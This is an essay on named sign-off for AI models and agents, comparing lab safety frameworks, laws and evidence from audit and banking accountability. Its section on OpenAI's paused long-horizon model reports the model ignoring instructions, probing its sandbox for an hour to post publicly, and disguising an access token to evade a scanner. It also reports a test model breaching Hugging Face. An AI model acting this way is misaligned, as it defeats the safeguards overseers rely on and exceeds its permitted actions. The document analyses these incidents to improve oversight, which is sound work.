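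Anthropic comes closest to having a named signer. Its experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. The policy identifies them only by office, but their names are public. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as the Responsible Scaling Officer. He has the technical knowledge, but as chief science officer he is also close to the work he approves. The policy doesn't specify what happens if he and the chief executive disagree.

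Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They receive the internal criticism as well as the report, whereas the NASA officials who launched Challenger never learned of the engineers' objections. The board and trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Requiring more signatures in this case seems sensible, because that argument could justify almost any release.

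Google is the least specific. Its 2025 framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), gave examples of the bodies that would approve a response to a dangerous capability, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The April 2026 version has three sentences on governance, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". In a separate update on its AI work, Google (2026) mentions a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. Customers can't find out from the framework who answers for each release, though Google may know.

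### Capability thresholds

All three companies use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, so it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm, so it needs sufficient safeguards while it is still in development.

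OpenAI's Astra model shows how this works when the evidence is incomplete. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. After more tests, it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

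A signer is right to act on "cannot rule out", because waiting for proof would have let the work continue for 25 days under weaker rules. If a new model gives odd results on the retailer's test orders, the retailer could likewise lower the refund cap before investigating.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as an early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, Google may respond in part by moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company respond to a warning by making later warnings less likely, so someone outside the team developing the model should have to agree to the change.

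Some capabilities are hard to define. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain, the faster year would bring an 81-fold gain.

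In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if research would have slowed to a threefold gain without AI, and AI brought it back up to ninefold, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI was doing much of the work. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may just continue. The rule makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of how much the company depends on its models.

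### From fixed triggers to judgement

Anthropic used to have triggers for reassessment that anyone with the training records could check. Its 2024 policy required a comprehensive reassessment of a model after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated further tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both produces a fourfold rise. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months.

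The original 2023 policy set a time limit of three months. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) says the company once finished its tests three days late because its teams were improving them. Anthropic concluded that the shorter interval made teams test often at the expense of testing well. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, a model passed its assessment only if the company found either that the model was far enough below the thresholds or that the stronger safeguards were in place. The original policy went further and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

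Anthropic replaced these rules in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It now commits to delaying only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, but remains free to pause in others. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of reassessing at fixed intervals of computing power. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to do so after it determines that the risks significantly exceed those it has analysed. The policy sets no deadline for that determination.

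The old trigger was easy to check but only loosely related to danger, since a fourfold rise might produce a much more dangerous model or just a better one. The new trigger is more closely related to danger, but the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is significantly more capable. The two would probably work best together, as with the refund agent's triggers.

Under the new policy, the company must use each Risk Report to review relevant decisions it has made since the last report to use models internally, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned. This practice is worth copying. When the refund agent's approval comes up for renewal, the signer could review every change that went ahead without a signature in the same way.

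Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One revised the rule on extra analyses, and three changed or clarified a capability threshold. An approval should therefore record which version of the rules the signer applied. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the signer broke a rule or followed one that has since changed.

### Writing down what would undo the approval

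Google DeepMind assesses a new model against its critical levels before first releasing it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. To check, Google compares versions after each round of further training, using general benchmarks and sometimes shorter forms of its danger tests.

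The second condition would have caught the change to the 737 MAX's software. The first is narrower, because a model that gains new tools or many more users but no new ability would not meet it. Google may still update its risk assessment for such a model after monitoring it in use.

OpenAI's governance framework covers that gap. Where the EU's rules apply, OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples include further training, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risks have changed. A reassessment may leave the safeguards unchanged. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI assessed two updated models and gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. It tested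 their dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning setting and their everyday safety at the lowest, which most people use.

An earlier requirement in the framework is the most useful one for a signer. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasoning. The people who understand the reasoning best therefore have to identify those conditions in advance. If a team at the retailer had done this for the refund agent, the second copy and the store credit might have been on the list from the start.

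The framework commits OpenAI to documenting these conditions, but a customer would need to see them, so a large customer should ask. If the supplier accepted a model's risks on the assumption that people would supervise it closely, a retailer that runs it unsupervised for eight hours would want to know.

Under these rules, companies also reopen a document but don't necessarily suspend the model's permission to run. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to withdraw a model from customers while it reassesses the risks. Withdrawing a model with millions of users could itself do harm. Pausing the refund agent is simpler because staff can take over its work.

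### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company paused a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, the company had announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's staff were making limited use of the model, under monitoring, when it began to do things that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

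In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

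In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its comments that this was to get past the scanner. Each step could look harmless to software that checked steps one at a time.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer jobs, and added a monitor that follows the whole job and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

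OpenAI handled the problem responsibly, but it gives little evidence to support restoring access. It provides no counts and acknowledges that a replayed job may run differently each time. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out. If the timeout contributed to the rating, the rating was too lenient. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't name anyone who decided to pause the model or bring it back.

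The main problem with approvals based on tests is how long the tests run. The model needed an hour to escape, so a 30-minute test would have shown a persistent model and an intact sandbox. Running more short tests doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a model has a 1% chance in any given hour of trying to get around a restriction. Fifty one-hour tests would miss this about 60% of the time, but a single 100-hour job would have a 63% chance of including at least one attempt. If the model looks for workarounds only after several hours of failure, one-hour tests will never reveal it.

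The signer should therefore record the longest job that the tests covered and treat any longer job as a material change. The refund agent normally handles one request at a time. If the retailer gave it a weekend to clear 5,000 disputed returns, 1,000 tests on single requests would be weak evidence of how it would behave by the end of the job.

A first approval can also cover only a small trial, with a second signature required before anyone expands it. OpenAI could easily pause its model because only a limited group of staff depended on it. Even so, the trial had lasting effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

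### Approval before release

A review at release comes too late for a model that can do damage during training or testing. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

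OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory when its more capable models are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin also reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which the company thought no longer suited the systems it was building.

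On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called this an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

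By November, OpenAI had rules for three stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing a model in sandboxes during research, testing and closely monitoring it during internal use, and protecting against misuse at scale after release. A model needs a review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

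Reviewing each move to a new audience is better than a single approval at the end, because the risk changes each time. A model in research can attack its sandbox, and once staff use it, it can also reach the company's code. The retailer could use the same stages for the refund agent, with one approval for tests on invented orders, another for drafting refunds that staff send, and a third for issuing refunds on its own. The signer at each later stage would have evidence from the stage before.

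### What the law requires when a model changes

Company frameworks like these have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a modification is substantial, so each company sets its own threshold but has to disclose it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

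New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, the law largely follows California's approach to changed models. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about changes. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer must update its report on a model when the justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI's wording comes from this requirement. If the cause is a deliberate change the developer made to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

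The Code also requires a developer to consider its most capable models every six months. According to OpenAI, no update is necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work, but customers may keep using the old model long after the new one is released.

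None of the three appears to require a particular person to sign a statement that a model is safe enough to release. All three place the duties on companies, and the Code calls for companies to assign responsibility for risk internally.

California nearly required a signature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the state's attorney general. The statement would have assessed the harm the model could do and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent it. It would also have described how the signing officer checked compliance, including which materials they reviewed.

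Listing the materials reviewed makes this statement better than most sign-off forms. QinetiQ's adviser on the Nimrod, for example, could not truthfully have listed BAE's reports. But a yearly statement could miss several changes to the model. An early draft also required signing under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The bill's signature requirement was not among his reasons, but SB 53, which passed the following year, did not include one.

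### Outside assessors

None of the three companies' frameworks requires anyone outside the company to agree before it releases a model, though outsiders can still look for mistakes. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors. The assessment protocol covers conflicts of interest, disputes and when the assessors may publish.

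Critics thought the access fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo's terms let it speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

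OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, wrote that assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides may be right, because assessors learn different things from models and from people. An assessor with access to the model can test whether it escapes from a sandbox, but probably has to talk to someone to learn that nobody had switched on the monitoring. Similarly, people at RAF Kinloss knew things about the Nimrod that weren't in its safety case. Requiring OpenAI's involvement is most likely to put off an employee whose concern is about OpenAI.

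Anthropic's rules for outside review are more detailed about independence. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see the whole Risk Report, except anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and publish their comments. But the policy requires a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. Reviewers get the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so their criticism may come too late to affect the current decision, though it can embarrass the company or influence the next one.

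### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also needs employees who feel able to speak up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

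The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Five weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

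The public record doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and a sensitive detail about a model could help an attacker. But colleagues who can't tell what was forbidden may keep quiet about things they are allowed to say. Thiokol took McDonald off his job for what he told the investigators, and an engineer who saw that had good reason to stay quiet, whatever the written policy allowed.

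Written protections would have to be specific to help. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose a recipient who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about that officer goes to at least one board member. These internal channels wouldn't cover a conversation with an outside evaluator. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but outside evaluators are not among those recipients. A company that invites evaluators in should write down beforehand what its staff may tell them, and let staff raise a concern with an evaluator without first asking the managers whose decision is in question.

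## Whether signing in one's own name improves decisions

A company that asks for a named signer usually hopes that someone who expects to answer for an agent will read the file more carefully and be more willing to refuse approval. If signing doesn't have that effect, the signature may still show who was responsible, but it won't make the agent safer.

A fair test of whether signing in one's own name improves decisions has to count both the bad agents and the good ones that signers refuse, because more refusals alone would not be an improvement. Suppose a signer reviews 100 files, ten of which contain a serious fault, and refuses five of the faulty ones and none of the others. If fear of blame then makes her refuse a fifth of the remaining files at random, she will stop one more bad agent and 18 good ones.

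Much of the real-world evidence comes from accounting, where governments have several times made people vouch personally for a company's figures.

### Officers who certify their company's accounts

In June 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their latest reports were accurate. Anyone who certified falsely risked civil and criminal penalties (Journal of Accountancy, 2002). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed a month later, made certification a permanent duty.

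*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* examined 688 companies that had to certify their earnings numbers by 14 August. Share prices should have moved if investors had learned anything new from the signatures, but they didn't, either for the companies that certified or for those that missed the deadline. Co-author Bruce Haslem explained that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad", according to his university (FSU, 2007).

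Banks were a partial exception. Shares in the 42 bank holding companies under the order beat the market by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on the day the companies certified. The gain was larger at banks whose assets were hard for outsiders to judge. A signature may be worth more to people who can't check the work themselves.

But share prices reflect only what investors learned, and a chief executive could have spent weeks checking the accounts without changing the company's share price. The order also applied to reports that companies had already published, so it could not have affected how carefully anyone prepared them.

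The permanent rule is even harder to assess, because Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors, restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies assess their own financial controls. If accounts became more reliable after 2002, nobody can say how much the signatures contributed.

### Auditors who sign their own names

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts. In the UK, partners used to sign with the firm's name only. The Companies Act 2006 required them to sign their own names, starting with financial years that ended in April 2009.

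*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared the first year under the rule with the period before it. Abnormal accruals fell. These are the parts of reported profit that depend on accounting judgement and that a statistical model can't explain, and a large amount can be a sign of manipulation. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings threshold, which can also be a sign of manipulation. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and audit fees rose. The improvement in quality generally remained when the companies were compared with similar ones in the United States and other European countries.

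A qualified report is usually the closest an auditor comes to refusing to sign, so this study fits the claimed mechanism especially well. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (Liu, 2017) found that the information available to financial analysts in the UK also improved, partly because audits were better.

The timing is a problem, though, because the rule took effect just after the 2008 financial crisis, when any sensible auditor would have had more reservations. Comparing the UK with other countries removes this effect only if the crisis affected them all in the same way. The Companies Act also made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly include misleading material in an audit report, so partners took on a new legal risk around the time they began signing their names.

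*The facade of accountability* (2025), a more recent study of the same UK rule, reached the opposite result. It compared UK companies with those in four European markets that had adopted partner signatures earlier. After the UK rule took effect, abnormal accruals rose, and so did manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to improve the current year's profit. The paper argues that the signature became a ceremony that made companies look well audited, though the figures can't show anyone's motives. A different comparison group was enough to turn an improvement into a decline, which should lower confidence in both studies.

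The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures before it introduced a similar rule. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with UK audits from when the UK had no such rule. They found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality, and their checks suggested they would have detected an economically meaningful effect.

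### The American compromise

In 2009 the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, suggested that partners sign audit reports in their own names. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would make them feel more accountable. Investor groups agreed. Audit firms replied that partners were accountable already and that signatures would expose them to more lawsuits. After six years of argument, the regulator settled for requiring firms to name the partner on a separate online form within 35 days of the report's filing. That rule has applied since 31 January 2017, and the partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

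*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found better audits, shorter delays and higher fees in the first year of partner identification. But it compared that year with the one before, so audits might have improved anyway.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) tested that possibility in *What's in a Name?*. Their before-and-after comparison, which covered 2,203 to 3,226 companies depending on the measure, also showed some improvement. They then added two control groups. One consisted of large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. The other consisted of companies that had received their audit reports shortly before the rule began. If naming the partner had caused the improvement, it should have been larger at the companies where the name was newly disclosed.

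Quality did not improve on eight of the nine measures. On the ninth, companies newly covered by the rule recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Fees rose about 4% compared with the first control group but not the second.

A study can also find no effect because it is too small, so the range of effects it can rule out matters. For abnormal accruals, the US results were consistent with anything from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li estimated a fall of 0.041 in the UK, more than twice the largest fall in the US range. An effect as big as the British one therefore seems unlikely in the United States, at least in the first year. A longer study could still find an effect, because companies often take two or three years to correct false accounts.

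Cunningham and colleagues did find lower abnormal accruals among clients with weak financial controls or a high risk of being sued. Perhaps a partner whose name is public takes more care when trouble already looks likely. But the researchers tested many subgroups, and a few would probably show an effect by chance.

Early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms naming who led each audit appeared, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

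### Why the audit studies disagree

Signing may have added little to US auditors' accountability, because their regulator could already inspect their work and penalise them personally, and investors could sue. Lawsuits were a smaller threat in the UK, which didn't allow American-style class actions, so a signature may have added more there.

The form may also be a poor substitute for signing, because partners don't see their names on the report as they finish it and few people will look up the form. Those who wanted a real signature tend to favor this explanation. But Dutch partners signed the reports themselves and their audits didn't measurably improve, which counts against it.

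None of these studies could directly measure whether a partner had worked harder or caught more errors. They relied on signs such as abnormal accruals, which can also change when a company's business changes. Higher fees are just as ambiguous, because they might pay for a closer look at the accounts or for paperwork that protects the partner. In 2009 the audit firm PwC warned that partners worried about personal liability might become less willing to use their judgement.

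The US result is probably the most relevant to the retailer. The retailer's software already records which account approved a change, and Ruth Hallam, the risk owner in the specimen attestation, knows that her manager can look it up, so adding her name to a form may change little. Adding a name could matter more at a company where "the operations team" approves agents and nobody can tell who read the file.

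### What bankers told their regulator

The UK's Senior Managers Regime goes further than a signature by making named executives answer for whole areas of a bank or insurer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms, reviewed the regime after four years in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It invited 140 firms to answer a survey, and 120 did.

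Of the senior managers who replied to the survey, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% reported an improvement in how they and their immediate colleagues worked. Half of the firms also thought the industry had become more averse to risk, which some attributed partly to uncertainty about what they had to document. It's unclear from the survey whether this meant fewer reckless loans or more memos written for self-protection.

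Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered less than 10% of about 1,500 firms. That is a minor weakness, since 120 replies are enough to show what most firms would say. A bigger weakness is that the firms were answering their own regulator about rules it had helped to write. The PRA acknowledged this and advised some caution.

Its less subjective figures are also less encouraging:

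- **Misconduct reports.** Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who between them held around 7,850 posts. It called the total modest but couldn't say what number would be right. Sixteen could mean that senior managers behaved well or that firms rarely reported them.
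- **Pay.** Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they cut someone's variable pay. The figures did not show that the regime had added to these cuts.
- **Employees' views.** In a separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, 66% of employees agreed in 2019 that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. In 2016 the figure was 58%.

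The employees' survey is the most useful of the three because managers weren't rating themselves. But it covered a wider range of staff over time, so the two percentages come from partly different groups of people. There was also no similar group of banks outside the regime for comparison.

Australia introduced its own version for banks, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. It found that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable, which led them to manage risks more actively and diligently. The researchers also talked to people who reported to the executives, so the findings don't rest only on the executives' own accounts. But all of these people were describing diligence, and the evidence doesn't show how many bad decisions it prevented.

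In October 2026 the FCA proposed shrinking the UK regime by approving fewer senior managers and scrapping the Certification Regime, under which firms confirm each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*). The government wants to cut the burden on firms without lowering standards (HM Treasury, 2025, *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime*). If the change goes ahead, researchers could compare roles that no longer need approval with similar roles that still do. They should start collecting data before the rules change, which nobody seems to have done before the regime began in 2016.

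### When having to explain a decision helps

Psychologists can avoid many of these problems by assigning people at random. In a typical experiment, everyone does the same judgement task, but the researchers tell some of them that they will have to justify their answers to somebody.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that accountability could improve people's judgement, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking if people learned about it before forming an opinion, and if their audience:

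- had views they didn't know
- cared about accuracy
- cared more about how they reached the decision than about how it turned out
- was reasonably well informed
- had a legitimate reason to ask

People who know what their audience wants to hear often just agree with it. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend the decision. Accountability can also make people try so hard to consider everything that irrelevant details sway them, which is another reason to keep a signer's file short.

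An ordinary sign-off can easily fail several of these conditions. If Hallam's boss has already announced that the refund agent will launch on Monday, Hallam knows what her audience thinks. If she expects questions only after a disaster, she has more reason to collect excuses than to look for faults. The ten minutes of questions suggested earlier would help with both problems, provided she knows before she opens the file that she will be questioned, and the person asking has no stake in the launch. The questions should follow a refusal as well as an approval.

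Later research complicates the advice to judge people by how they decide rather than by how things turn out. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for their methods, by a margin that grew over time. However, accountability for methods did more to help people share useful knowledge.

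Those forecasters kept finding out whether they had been right. Hallam might approve an agent four times a year and never see it fail, even if her checks were poor, so her manager could learn very little about her from the results. Planted changes, like those suggested for the company with 300 agents, would let her manager judge her on results as well.

### The signing-at-the-top affair

For several years, behavioural scientists thought that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported this effect in 2012. In one of their laboratory experiments, 37% of those who signed first overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed last. In a field experiment with a US car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than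 those who signed last, even though this could raise their premiums. Government agencies began moving the signature lines on their forms to the top.

In 2020 the original researchers and two others published six new experiments with almost 5,800 participants, including a close repeat of an original laboratory experiment. Signing first made no difference. They also noticed that the two groups of customers in the old insurance data had very different mileages before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

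The following year Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, customers were as likely to have driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, which would not be true of any real group of drivers. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. In 2023 the blog reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments too. Dan Ariely, who had supplied the insurance data, and Francesca Gino, who was responsible for that laboratory experiment, have both denied fabricating data.

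The experiments mainly compared two places to sign, so they don't prove that signatures don't work, although the affair is sometimes retold that way. The people signing were also reporting on themselves and could gain by lying, whereas Hallam is judging somebody else's work and is more likely to overlook a fault than to lie about one. The affair does give the retailer reason not to expect any benefit from moving the signature line.

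### A trial with people who approve AI agents

None of the studies above tested people deciding whether an AI agent may run, but some older experiments on automation come closer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave bad advice. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer mistakes caused by trusting the aid.

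In an earlier experiment with professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often. Like the US auditors, the pilots may have felt responsible already. People who feel responsible may also be more careful in general, so the second finding doesn't show that a company can make people feel responsible by having them sign a form.

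A trial could directly test whether signing in one's own name improves decisions about AI agents. The organisers would recruit people who approve software changes at work and give each of them 20 agent files to approve or refuse. Four of the files would contain a serious planted fault, such as test scores from an earlier model. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would sign in their own names, and the other half would approve anonymously. Both groups would get the same files, pay and amount of time.

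Employers must not be able to trace the anonymous reviewers' answers, for example through a login. If these reviewers suspected that they could be traced, both groups would feel watched and the trial might miss a real effect. An outside statistician could hold the codes that link people to their answers. The named reviewers would need to believe that their names mattered, so the organisers should show each name to the people who run the agents. Employers should promise not to use the results in decisions about pay or promotion, which would be fairer but would also remove some of the pressure a real signer feels.

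The trial should measure how many faulty files each group refuses, how many sound ones it refuses, how long reviewers take, and whether their reasons identify the planted fault. Without the reasons, a reviewer who refused a faulty file because of its formatting would count as having caught the fault. The people marking the reasons shouldn't know which group wrote them.

Suppose anonymous reviewers catch half of the faults and signing raises that to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 388 decisions on faulty files in each group if every decision came from a different person. If each reviewer judged four faulty files, it would need perhaps 620, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. That means about 156 reviewers in each group, or 312 in all. If each file took half an hour, the trial would take about 3,120 hours, or nearly two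 years of one person's working time. A retailer wouldn't pay for that, but a regulator or a large AI company easily could.

The trial would be more useful with a third group of 156 reviewers, who would sign their names and know in advance that an independent person would question them about one randomly chosen file. If they did much better than those who only signed, companies should put their effort into the questioning. If both groups that signed refused more of the sound files and caught no more faults, signing would have made reviewers more cautious without making them better at the job.

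The organisers should also bring some of the reviewers back after six months, in case any benefit fades as signing becomes routine.

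## Where blame falls when a signed-off system fails

Even careful signers will approve some faulty agents, and the company then has to decide who answers for the damage. If ten people approved the refund agent, perhaps none of them will answer for it, but if only Ruth Hallam approved it, she may take the blame for things she couldn't control.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political scientist, used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any official morally responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. Thompson thought both usual answers distorted the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical answer holds whoever is at the top responsible for everything, and the collective answer blames the group as a whole.

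Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely. People make excuses about cause ("It would have launched without me") and about knowledge ("Nobody told me about the second copy"). Thompson tried to work out when such excuses reduce someone's responsibility.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out $48,000 because the operations manager cut the log checks to one a day. If he never told Hallam, she has a good excuse and he doesn't. If he told her and she let the agent keep running, they are both responsible. These questions take longer to answer when more people are involved, but a dated record of who knew what would settle most of them.

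A named sign-off resembles the hierarchical answer because Hallam is held responsible for an agent that other people built. In Thompson's view, this is fair only to the extent that she knew what she was approving and was free to refuse.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) raises the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The blame usually falls on the nearest operator, who had limited control over what the system did.

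One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought there was too much cooling water, so they shut off pumps that were supplying it. They couldn't read the water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on "human error".

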